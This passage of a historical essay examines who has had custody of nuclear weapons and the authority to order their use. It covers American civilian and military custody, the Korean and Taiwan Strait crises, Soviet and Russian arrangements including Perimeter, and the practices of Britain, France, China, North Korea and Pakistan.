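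Other parts of Blair's account are weaker. In 2004 he wrote that the 1977 change came just after an article he had co-written on terrorist threats to nuclear forces, which suggests that his warnings prompted it. The command's history, which he quoted in 2015, attributes the change to crew schedules. These locks were also not PALs in the strict sense. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that a PAL is inside the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled the launch of the missile. He also argues that officials designed PALs to deal with the physical capture of weapons, not to restrain American launch crews. This is too sweeping, since one of Wiesner's four aims was to stop unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces", though he was writing about Europe.

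It is also unclear what order the command would have evaded. Kennedy's memorandum of June 1962 covered only NATO weapons. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials put off a decision on the missile that August, pending a feasibility report. McNamara may have remembered a later decision, or one he had only intended to make. Either way, McNamara, the department's civilian head for seven years, was mistaken about who could launch its missiles.

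### What the locks changed

Where commanders kept the codes away from the weapons, PALs made it physically harder to use a weapon without permission. A mutinous allied unit, or an American crew in a panic, could have a complete bomb and still be unable to set it off. The locks restored the protection that removable capsules had given but slowed the forces less, because commanders could send a code across an ocean in seconds but had to fly a capsule.

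The same convenience makes a code a weaker safeguard in another respect. Moving capsules to a base took a presidential order, a custodian and a receipt, and civilians outside the military knew about it. Commanders can pass a code down to a unit, or leave it in a launch centre for years, without civilian leaders noticing. Wiesner told Kennedy that officers at any level of command could hold the code. Rules that the lock could not enforce therefore determined whether the president, a general or a sergeant had control.

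PALs left custody with the armed forces, which still guarded and maintained the locked weapons. The AEC developed the locks but did not become the independent keeper of the codes. Today the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes to the president and the launch crews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*. Both are part of the Department of Defense, so the arrangement has no equivalent of the civilian custodian who answered to a separate commission.

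A lock also does nothing to restrain a president who gives a reckless order, or a commander with both the code and advance permission who misreads a warning. The policy review that Kennedy commissioned in 1961 recommended that local commanders in Europe not fire nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the president "or those to whom his authority had been transmitted". That exception allowed for Eisenhower's advance permissions, which Kennedy kept.

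In 1978 the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concluded that the Pentagon had won its battle for custody but "was soon to lose the war for control", and suggested that Holifield's report might have been decisive. That conclusion fits Europe, where Kennedy took over each decision to send more warheads to allied forces and ordered locks that the Joint Chiefs thought excessive. It fits the long-range forces much less well, because Minuteman crews could launch independently until 1977, when the system was changed so that crew members could nap, and submarine crews kept that ability for almost two decades after 1978.

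## Did civilian custody change anything that happened?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but civilians had custody of most of the American stockpile for only about a decade of that time. Civilian custody would probably have slowed any use of the bomb in the late 1940s, and it may have encouraged the belief that the bomb was unlike other weapons. But in the crises of the 1950s, the restraint came from presidents, who worried about allies and a wider war. Presidents continued to hold back after the armed forces had most of the weapons.

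### Delay in the late 1940s

In 2012 Wellerstein made a cautious case that custody mattered. He thinks Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the military's enthusiasm for the bomb and to treat it as something special. He suspects that a more cavalier attitude could have been disastrous, especially in response to Soviet actions in Europe and Chinese actions in Asia. But he concedes that the AEC's custody did not guarantee that the military couldn't have "run amok" with the weapons, and that the AEC did not keep the stockpile to a reasonable size. The AEC had built more than 12,000 weapons by 1959, though with presidents' approval and at the services' urging.

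The best evidence of delay comes from September 1948. According to Wellerstein's 2025 book, Truman heard at a meeting with military leaders that storing bombs in Britain would save ten days in an emergency. The bombs were still in the United States partly because of civilian custody, since Lilienthal accepted that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

Civilian custody was not the main reason the Air Force was slow. General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, wanted four remedies that year: a simpler bomb, a stockpile of 200, more assembly teams and Air Force control of the stockpile. Only the last concerned custody. As late as August, the atomic strike force had no standard procedure for a national emergency, according to Wainstein and colleagues. Secrecy also held back training, because soldiers needed a full FBI investigation even to look at an empty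 bomb casing. But secrecy had already hampered air planners in 1945 and 1946, when the Army had the bombs.

The delay never made a difference, because Truman never ordered an attack. At the September meeting, he said he prayed he would never have to order one, but would if it became necessary.

### Korea

When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the AEC still held every nuclear capsule. Truman refused repeated military requests to deploy nuclear weapons for possible use in Korea, according to Kirkus Reviews' account of Wellerstein's book, although he did send nine complete bombs to Guam in 1951. He could have released the rest at any time, so his refusal to use them was an exercise of use authority, not an effect of civilian custody. Custody would have mattered if a commander had tried to act alone, but no commander is known to have done so.

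Eisenhower was more willing. Three weeks after taking office, he suggested using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that the armistice talks had placed off limits to attack. The American commander in Korea believed the area was full of enemy troops and supplies. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise even to mention atomic weapons to the allies yet, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

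The Army's chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, doubted the weapons would be effective. In late March he said that the enemy had dug in along a front of 150 miles, and that tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an explosion. He thought the ports of Pusan and Inchon, which supplied his own side, were much better targets. General Vandenberg of the Air Force hoped any atomic bombs would be used against bases in Manchuria, where he expected them to be effective. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* also records the views of seven civilian consultants whom the National Security Council had asked to study the cost of defence. They thought combat would test the weapons better than trials at home, and wanted to know why the State Department objected to using them.

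One of the consultants, Deane Malott, told Eisenhower on 31 March that the United States should use "a couple of atomic weapons" in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps it should, but that the effect on allies would be very serious because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that he and John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

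By May 1953 the generals were telling the council that no operation outside Korea could succeed without a considerable number of atomic weapons, though they still saw little use for them inside Korea. Eisenhower pressed the point, suggesting that atomic bombs might be cheaper than shipping ordinary ammunition across the Pacific to fire at dugouts. Walter Bedell Smith, the acting Secretary of State, then warned that widening the war would probably make NATO fall apart for a time. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Eisenhower's answer that the country desperately needed its allies. Because of the armistice in July, he did not have to choose between widening the war and keeping the alliance together.

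The AEC still had nearly all the weapons that spring, and its chairman attended the meeting on 31 March. The published records of these four meetings have gaps, but they do not show anyone treating AEC custody as an obstacle. The participants argued about targets, allies, cost and what the Soviet Union might do. They had no need to discuss the AEC, because the president could order it to hand over the bombs.

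### The Taiwan Strait

In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off its coast that the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan still held. Admiral Arthur Radford reported in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that the heads of the American Air Force and Navy disagreed with the head of the Army about defending such islands. According to the State Department, General Matthew Ridgway of the Army dissented at the National Security Council from the majority, which favoured defending them.

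Dulles was also wary at first. In a paper published by the State Department, he wrote that a commitment to Quemoy would strain American alliances, especially because it would probably lead the United States to use atomic weapons first. By March 1955 he had changed his mind. According to Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, he told Eisenhower that the United States should help defend Quemoy and the nearby Matsu islands and that this would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed. China offered talks in April, and the crisis passed.

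The 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis is a better test, because by then the armed forces held more than half the stockpile. Morton Halperin, who wrote a secret study of the crisis in 1966, told the National Security Archive (2021) that the American forces near Taiwan had nuclear weapons on board and had trained only for nuclear war. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists writes that Air Force headquarters assured its Pacific commanders any assault on the islands would bring immediate nuclear retaliation, "assuming presidential approval". According to the History News Network's *Eisenhower Advisers Discussed Using Nuclear Weapons in China*, General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed to start by dropping 10- to 15-kiloton bombs on airfields near the port of Amoy. CBS News reported that he saw no alternative to striking as far north as Shanghai if that failed to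 stop an invasion.

Eisenhower told the services to plan for conventional bombing first and to use no nuclear weapons without his permission. According to the National Security Archive (2008), his government had recognised that fallout would kill civilians on Nationalist territory as well as in China, and that the war might escalate. The order astonished Air Force leaders, and commanders in the Pacific worried about running short of conventional bombs, but they rewrote their plans. The forces had complete weapons and wanted to use them early, so it was the president's authority over use, rather than civilian custody, that restrained them. Eisenhower's broad advance permission of 1957 to use nuclear weapons had not yet taken effect.

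Still, Eisenhower had less freedom than this suggests. The Joint Chiefs kept reminding him that they could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. Halperin believes that he was ready to use them, and that only China's decision not to invade prevented a nuclear war. That is too certain, since Eisenhower might have refused again and let Quemoy fall. But an invasion would have forced him to choose between using nuclear weapons and losing Quemoy, because his government had built its forces around those weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes the policy behind this. Eisenhower's National Security Council adopted it in October 1953, making nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The services could hardly have followed that policy if the AEC had kept the weapons. Military custody therefore affected the crisis by helping to create a force that could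 do little without nuclear weapons.

### Fear of retaliation, or a norm?

One explanation for presidents' restraint is that a nuclear attack would have brought nuclear retaliation, so the risks always outweighed the benefits. War on the Rocks argues this for the whole Cold War. It fits 1958, when Washington assumed that the Soviet Union and China would respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the Chinese mainland. It fits Korea less well, because China had no bomb and the Soviet Union had few, although Collins worried about a nuclear attack on Pusan. As Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo*, it also cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none.

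Tannenwald's own explanation is a norm, which she defines as a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. Few people held it in August 1945, when about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. She traces its growth to several causes, including the United Nations' 1948 definition of "weapons of mass destruction" and worldwide protests after the 1954 hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the belief and campaigned against it, but they had to deal with allies and voters who held it. In 1958 Eisenhower remarked that world opinion did more than the new thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies.

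Tannenwald also lists Truman's refusal to give the military custody among the early decisions that set the bomb apart from other weapons. If she is right, civilian custody could have kept restraining presidents after the AEC lost custody of the weapons. This seems to me the most plausible way it could have had a lasting effect, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of Truman's own feelings.

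Horror at the atomic bombing of Japan led Truman to halt it before the Atomic Energy Commission existed. The same horror may explain both his refusal to transfer the bombs to the military and his reluctance to use them. The norm against using nuclear weapons also grew strongest in the late 1950s, just as the armed forces were taking over most of the stockpile, so it did not depend on civilians keeping the weapons.

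Scholars still dispute how strong the norm against using nuclear weapons is. *Nuclear Shibboleths* faults earlier work for overlooking how people contest norms, and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* describes research that challenges the idea of a nuclear taboo in several countries.

### Were civilians more cautious than officers?

The argument for civilian custody usually assumes that civilians were more reluctant than military officers to use nuclear weapons. Truman and Lilienthal fit that assumption well, as do Twining in 1958 and General Curtis LeMay, who, according to the National Security Archive, was among the Air Force leaders who favoured preventive war in the 1940s. Other cases don't fit. Malott and his fellow consultants were civilians, as were Dulles and the three men who pressed Truman for military custody in 1948, Forrestal, Symington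 and Royall. Collins, Bradley and Ridgway were generals. Eisenhower, a retired general in a civilian office, argued for using atomic weapons in Korea despite the doubts of serving officers, then overruled serving officers who wanted to use them against China.

A person's service and job predicted caution better than whether he was a soldier or a civilian. Air Force officers tended to favour atomic attack, which was their service's main mission. Army officers, whose troops and ports were within reach of retaliation, tended to be more cautious, but their reasons differed from Truman's. Truman objected to killing women and children, however well the bombs worked, while Collins objected that they would not work well against entrenched troops. Better bombs or targets might have changed Collins's mind.

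Even officers who favored restraint could still support attacks on cities. In the winter of 1947–48, Air Force planners developed the idea of "killing a nation" by attacking 70 Soviet cities as a whole. General Carl Spaatz, the Air Force chief of staff, disagreed, but his alternative was to bomb industrial areas in about twenty cities, according to Wainstein and colleagues.

### Accidents and the Minot flight

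The armed forces also made serious mistakes in looking after the weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to the first, backup systems, training and a strong safety culture can make serious accidents extremely rare. According to the second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, accidents are inevitable where many parts interact in unexpected ways and people have little time to correct an error. Sagan found enough near misses in the history of American nuclear forces to favour Perrow's theory.

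Several of Sagan's examples came from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on missiles at Vandenberg base in California, then launched another missile from the same base in a scheduled test, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for an attack. At Malmstrom base in Montana, men rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service bypassed safeguards against an unauthorised launch. Sagan also found that organisations learned little from such episodes, partly because they had reasons to hide them.

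A civilian agency would have had some of the same faults, since the AEC's laboratory had designed the weapons that turned out to be unsafe in 1959. Keeping the capsules separate from the weapons did protect against a nuclear explosion in a crash, but this would have worked just as well if a military officer had held the capsules.

The clearest later failure of custody began at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 29 August 2007. Airmen loaded a B-52 with twelve cruise missiles bound for retirement, without noticing that six still carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew the next day to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where a crew inspecting the missiles that evening discovered the warheads. For about a day and a half, the Air Force did not know that six of its warheads were missing from storage.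 The following June, after a second mistake, involving nuclear missile parts, came to light, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff.

The Minot crew did not know they were carrying the weapons and had no order to use them, so the president's authority was never in question. A custodian from a separate agency, who had to sign for each live warhead, might well have caught the error. But the Air Force already required several checks, and its personnel skipped them. An outside custodian would have helped only by doing the job more carefully than the Air Force personnel did.

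### What one history can show

The armed forces held no nuclear weapons during the Berlin blockade and more than half of them by the second Taiwan crisis, yet nobody used one in either crisis or in the crises between them. This is enough to reject the claims that only civilian custody prevented nuclear war and that military custody would quickly cause one. It cannot show whether the transfer to military custody made nuclear war more likely.

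Suppose military custody raised the chance of nuclear use in a serious crisis from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Three such crises, say the two over Taiwan and the one over Cuba, would still pass without nuclear use about 51 per cent of the time. If custody made no difference and the chance stayed at 5 per cent, the figure would be about 86 per cent. Three crises without nuclear use would therefore favour the view that custody made no difference by less than two to one, even though the other view involves four times the danger. These percentages are invented, but three cases would be too few to settle the question with any plausible ones.

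Much else also changed while custody was moving from civilian to military hands. Between 1948 and 1958 the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal, the American stockpile grew more than a hundredfold, a new president took office and public opinion turned against the bomb. The effect of custody is hard to separate from the effects of these changes, because there is no comparison case in which the United States kept its weapons in civilian custody through the same decade.

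The minutes of the crisis meetings show which reasons officials gave for holding back, and custody was not among them. The minutes are much weaker evidence about whether custody prevented unauthorised use. If the lack of a nuclear capsule ever kept a commander from doing something rash, he would have had no reason to report it, and nobody in Washington would have known.

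## How did the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and North Korea arrange custody?

The Soviet Union, like the United States, first left its bombs with the agency that made them and later moved them to the armed forces. Britain gave its bombs to the Royal Air Force from the start. In France, gendarmes watch over the weapons that the air force and navy operate. China has long stored most of its warheads away from its missile units. Outsiders do not know who keeps North Korea's weapons. All five countries have reserved the right to order nuclear use for their top political leaders, although Soviet generals may have been able to use the weapons without such an order.

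### The first Soviet custodians

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Its army was still waiting for its first atomic weapons when Stalin died in March 1953, according to Smirnov and Zubok in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). Lavrenty Beria, who had run the security police, was in overall charge of the nuclear programme until his arrest in June 1953.

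The atomic agency under the Soviet Council of Ministers kept the bombs at first, followed by its successor, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. These bodies formed military units to accept, store and maintain the warheads, according to *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons") by Vladimir Verkhovtsev (2011), a former head of the Defence Ministry directorate that now does this work. He dates the Defence Ministry's takeover of the central storage bases to the beginning of 1958 in one passage and to August 1958 in another, so it may have happened in stages.

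The transfer took nine years from the first Soviet test, while the American one took two decades. But the Soviet agency was never a civilian check like the AEC. Soldiers did much of its work, and it had no independent commissioners with legal protection from dismissal.

According to a claim from the 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security police, had custody of the warheads until the late 1960s because the leadership feared they would be used in an internal power struggle. This conflicts with Verkhovtsev's account. An informant quoted by the CIA (1963) described a smaller role for the KGB. He said the Defence Ministry's artillery directorate stored and transported the warheads, and one of its generals coordinated site security with the KGB. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that KGB troops guarded the depots. Even without custody, armed guards could have stopped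 the army from taking a warhead, which may explain the claim that the KGB had custody.

Before the late 1960s, the Soviet Union's main physical safeguard was to keep warheads in depots apart from their missiles, sometimes many miles away. From the late 1960s, it routinely put warheads on long-range missiles and on submarines at sea, so for those weapons it had to rely on codes and procedures.

### The 12th Main Directorate

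The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry now takes warheads from the factory, moves them, services them and guards the large national storage sites. In the late 1990s it had about 30,000 people. At an air base, its troops keep each bomb until they load it on an aircraft that is ready to take off, and the crew takes custody only then. Like the AEC's custodians, the directorate stands between the crews and the weapons. But it answers to the same minister as the crews, and until 1998 the services ran many of the forward depots.

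Verkhovtsev writes that the directorate requires at least three people to work on a warhead together, under the rule "listen, do, check", and that all staff who handle warheads take a polygraph test. He also writes that Soviet and Russian warheads have never had an accident. That is hard to accept unless he means only warheads in the directorate's care, since the submarine K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 with nuclear missiles aboard.

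Russia says that it keeps all its shorter-range nuclear weapons in central storage. In 2017, *Lock Them Up*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, put their number at about 2,000 and reported that none were mounted on aircraft or missiles from day to day. "Central" is a loose term, because it seems to include about 35 depots that serve particular bases, often from right beside them. Since 2023, Russia and Belarus have said that some of these weapons are in Belarus.

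The break-up of the Soviet Union showed that a state can have nuclear weapons on its territory without controlling them. Ukraine had thousands in 1991, but officers loyal to Moscow had custody of them, and Ukraine could not fire them because Moscow had the codes. In February 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the return of the shorter-range weapons to Russia. He reached an agreement with Boris Yeltsin in April, and the last of those weapons left by train on the night of 5 May. The Ukrainian military had so little ability to monitor the withdrawal that it learned the weapons had gone only when Russia announced it.

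### Who could launch from Moscow

The best public account of Soviet and Russian launch procedures is *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on those forces. The chapter warns that almost no information about the command system is public, and much of what follows is therefore informed reconstruction.

The supreme commander, now the president, first issues a preliminary command that connects the links of the system. He can order a launch only after the early-warning network has transmitted a "missile attack" signal. The General Staff, the military's central planning body, then sends the forces the launch order and the release codes, which crews do not have beforehand.

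In a Russian first strike, there would be no incoming missiles to detect, so someone at the General Staff's command post would have to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the president, as supreme commander, and the defence minister. Unlike an American president, a Russian president therefore formally needs a second person's agreement to strike first. The check is weak because the president can replace the minister.

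These rules constrain the leader more than they constrain the generals. Blair (1993) argued in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Russian and American militaries both had every code they needed to order an all-out attack without their presidents.

The coup of August 1991 came closest to testing the Soviet arrangements. The plotters, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase were supposed to obey only him, but they lost contact with Moscow and then flew back there with their equipment. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) believed the plotters had all the launch codes. Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded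 that a launch had not required the leader's approval. He said control was "in the hands of the supreme generals of the army and the KGB", according to The Moscow Times.

Nobody tried to launch a nuclear weapon during the coup, so it does not prove that the generals could have. But Stepankov had access to the participants, and his finding agrees with Blair's. It is likely that for three days Gorbachev's captors could have ordered a nuclear attack and he could not, although he still had the recognised right to order one.

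The formal rule has not changed since. Russia's 2020 deterrence policy reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president (TASS, 2020). In November 2024, Putin replaced that policy with the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which allows nuclear use in more circumstances. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) still expects any decision to depend on Putin and his calculations.

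### Perimeter

A system that relied so heavily on Moscow might fail if an attack destroyed the city. Eisenhower had dealt with a similar danger by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a reserve system for sending the launch order, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West.

Perimeter uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order with its codes. Missiles in silos can then fire without their crews acting. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked a test. A command went from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which triggered a transmitter rocket at the Kapustin Yar range. The rocket's signal launched a long-range missile from Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka.

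Experts disagree about how much of this happens without a human decision. Blair, who had interviewed designers and operators, wrote in 1993 that the General Staff could activate the radio station in a crisis and leave it to operate on its own. If the station's equipment lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would form and transmit a launch order. A small team had only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

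By the account in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the designers did plan an automatic mode, in which the rockets would fly unless somebody cancelled the launch in time. The planners rejected it because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process. Instead, a surviving command centre may order retaliation if three conditions hold:

- its equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander
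- sensors record nuclear explosions on national territory
- the supreme commander has already given permission

By this account, Perimeter is a form of predelegation in which instruments check some of the conditions that Eisenhower's commanders had to judge for themselves.

The second account is more convincing because it is more recent and draws on Blair's later work as well as on Russian writing, but the question is not settled. *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes declassified interviews in which some former Soviet officials doubted that the system was ever fully deployed, while others said it might have been fully automatic.

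Two Soviet veterans argued that Perimeter would reduce the pressure on a leader to launch on an ambiguous warning, because the leader would know that retaliation was certain. One of them said it would "cool down all these hotheads", in a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. This is a sensible reason to build the system, but it depends on the leader trusting the machinery. Perimeter also did nothing to deter the United States while the Soviet Union kept it secret.

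### Britain

In Britain, civilians made the bombs and the armed forces kept them. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, more than a year before it had a squadron of bombers able to drop them. Since 1998 Britain's only nuclear weapons have been those designed for launch from Royal Navy submarines. The Atomic Weapons Establishment builds and maintains the warheads, and the navy stores those that are not at sea in a depot at Coulport in Scotland.

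Only the prime minister can authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons. In 1961 Harold Macmillan named two ministers to decide in his place if nobody could reach him. The following year the head of Bomber Command received permission to retaliate on his own responsibility if nuclear bombs had fallen on Britain and he could not contact the prime minister or a deputy.

Britain relies mainly on discipline to prevent unauthorised use. The BBC reported in 2007 that the RAF had armed its last nuclear bombs with a cylindrical key like one for a bicycle lock. When officials discussed coded locks for submarine missiles in the 1960s, the navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. A submarine crew still needs no code from ashore to fire. Several crew members must cooperate and two officers must authenticate the order, so a captain could not launch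 alone, though he probably could with the help of enough of his crew.

Each prime minister also writes a "letter of last resort" by hand soon after taking office. Identical copies go into a safe inside another safe on each of the four missile submarines. The captain opens the letter only if he concludes, after a series of checks, that an attack has destroyed the British government. The checks reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Former officials and historians have described four likely instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, put the submarine under an ally's command, or use your own judgement.

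The first three options keep the decision with an elected civilian, even after that person's death, while the last gives it to a naval officer. No prime minister has published a letter, so nobody can say how often the choice has been left to the captain. Unlike Perimeter, the letters do not depend on sensors or a radio network, and they allow a prime minister who sees no point in retaliating to rule it out.

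### France

France put the president's authority in writing before its first nuclear bombers entered service. A decree of January 1964 made the commander of the strategic air forces responsible for carrying out an attack on the order of the president, acting as chairman of the Defence Council. Opposition deputies complained that the constitution made the prime minister responsible for national defence and that a decree could not change this. One of them, François Mitterrand, later became president and said in 1983 that he himself was the deterrent.

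In France, the air force and navy operate the weapons, and the military branch of the state's Atomic Energy Commission designs and maintains the warheads. A special unit of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, guards the weapons. It answers to the defence minister rather than to the commanders of the bombers or submarines, so the people who would fire a weapon are not the only ones guarding it.

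French regulations call the wider system "government control". It must assure the president that the forces can carry out his order at any time and cannot act without it, which is almost exactly the always/never problem. An inspector of nuclear armaments, a senior officer outside the operational chain of command, checks that the safeguards work. The weapons also need codes from the president, though the technical details are secret.

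This is the surviving arrangement most like the AEC's custodians, in that a second organisation has to be satisfied. But everyone in it serves the executive, and most wear uniform. It protects the president against his forces but gives nobody a means of refusing him.

### China

China's leaders command nuclear weapons through the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that also has a state title. Xi Jinping, a civilian, chairs it, and nearly all the other members have been military officers. According to Chinese military texts, missile units must act only on the commission's orders. Observers can only infer how its members would reach a decision and whether Xi could act alone.

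China's Rocket Force operates the country's land-based missiles and has custody of most of its warheads. Analysts working from Chinese publications and satellite images think that a separate base stores the warheads, mainly in a tunnel complex in the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province, and sends small numbers out to the missile brigades. For decades, a brigade commander who wanted to launch without orders would usually have had no warhead. China has published little about coded locks, and storing warheads apart from missiles may have made them less necessary.

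That safeguard is now shrinking. China has built about 320 new missile silos, and American officials think it wants to be able to launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive, which it could not do with its own warheads stored in a mountain. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated for the first time that China might have put some warheads, about 24, on missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 put the stockpile in the low 600s and judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. Those missiles may not carry warheads, so the Pentagon's figure is not a count of weapons ready to fire. American officials also believe that Chinese submarines carry armed missiles on patrol, which would be a clearer break with the old practice.

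Xi has meanwhile removed much of the leadership of the Rocket Force, which keeps the warheads. In 2023 he replaced its commander and its political commissar, the party's senior representative there, with men from the navy and air force. The party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. This left only Xi and one other active member on the commission, which had started with seven.

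The purges show that Xi can dismiss the custodians at will. They also suggest that he did not trust them, just as more warheads were moving closer to the missiles. He might respond by keeping warheads in central storage longer or adding technical locks, but there is no public evidence that he has done either.

### North Korea

North Korea has published more about who may order nuclear use than about any other part of its nuclear system. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. He appoints the members of a command body that helps him make and carry out decisions about them. The law also allows nuclear use before an enemy strikes, if the leadership judges that an attack on itself or on the nuclear forces is imminent.

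If an enemy attack endangers the command system, North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. This probably means that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim or learn that he is dead. Some commentators have compared the provision to the Soviet Dead Hand, but the law does not require a machine, and North Korea has shown no network of sensors that could trigger one. The threat is useful to Kim even if no such orders exist, because South Korea has openly planned to kill the North's leaders in a war.

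Kim faces this trade-off more acutely than the other leaders. To make his nuclear threat credible, he must give someone complete weapons and the ability to launch them without him, yet he has good reason to fear a coup. In 2023, state media reported that North Korea had tested a management system called "Nuclear Trigger", which suggests some central technical control. It is unknown whether the missile units, a party department or a bodyguard force holds the warheads in peacetime.

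### Different custodians, the same authority

These five states have given custody to an atomic ministry, a special directorate, an air force, a navy and a missile force, with police watching in at least two of the states. The type of government does not predict the custodian well. Britain, a democracy, gave its armed services custody from the start, while the Soviet dictatorship kept bombs from its army for years.

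In every case, the top leadership kept the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. This is probably because a leader who lets an organisation store warheads can still move them or replace its chiefs, whereas one who gives up the final decision lets somebody else choose whether the country goes to nuclear war. The evidence for this is strongest in the formal rules, which leaders largely wrote. It is weaker for leaders' physical ability to exercise that authority, as Gorbachev's three days in Crimea showed. The known exceptions mostly concern the leader's death or isolation. In those cases, Russia relies on a surviving command post, Britain on a letter and North Korea, apparently, on orders given in advance.

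## Who holds the weapons in Pakistan, India and Israel?

Pakistan's army has controlled the country's nuclear weapons for as long as they have existed, although the law puts the prime minister in charge. In India, civilian scientists originally kept the nuclear parts and the armed forces kept the aircraft and missiles, but the navy now seems to have a few complete weapons at sea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen, who has done the most to reconstruct the history of its programme, believes that civilian agencies under the prime minister keep them.

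### The army's programme in Pakistan

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started Pakistan's weapons programme after the country lost a war with India in 1971, and he directed it until the army overthrew him in 1977. The military has controlled it since then, according to *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019). Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired brigadier who directed arms-control policy in the Strategic Plans Division, the military organisation that manages the arsenal.

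Elected governments returned to Pakistan in 1988 but had only nominal control of nuclear policy. In July 1993 President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civilian, handed all nuclear matters to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, shortly before resigning after a power struggle with the prime minister. Voters chose a new government that autumn, but the general kept the programme. This transfer went further than any American one, because Truman and Eisenhower gave the armed forces bombs but kept the main decisions about them.

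It was also unclear how much prime ministers knew. During the fighting with India at Kargil in 1999, President Clinton asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles. Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes, later wrote that Sharif seemed surprised. Pakistani officers denied this, and Sharif had an interest in appearing ignorant, so the story suggests but does not prove that he didn't know.

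The army could point to a serious failure by civilians. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose laboratory enriched uranium for the bombs, passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea while supervision was loose. General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power in 1999, took several years to bring the laboratories under control. The affair was a good argument for putting everything under one organisation, but a weaker one if senior officers had known about the sales, as Khan later alleged.

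### A civilian chairman and a military secretariat

Musharraf announced Pakistan's National Command Authority in February 2000. It is a committee of ministers and service chiefs that decides nuclear policy and has the formal authority to order nuclear use. In 2007, just after retiring from the army, President Musharraf issued an ordinance that made the president its chairman and the prime minister its vice-chairman, as Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* (2007) reported. His elected successor gave up the chair, and since 2010 a statute has assigned it to the prime minister.

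The Strategic Plans Division is the Authority's secretariat. It is led by a general and has more than 100 officers. It plans operations, develops and stores weapons, controls their movement and manages the budget. In the United States in the 1950s, the AEC, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project and the war planners of Strategic Air Command shared this work. Khan says the division acts on the prime minister's behalf and is the authority on "all things nuclear" in law and in fact.

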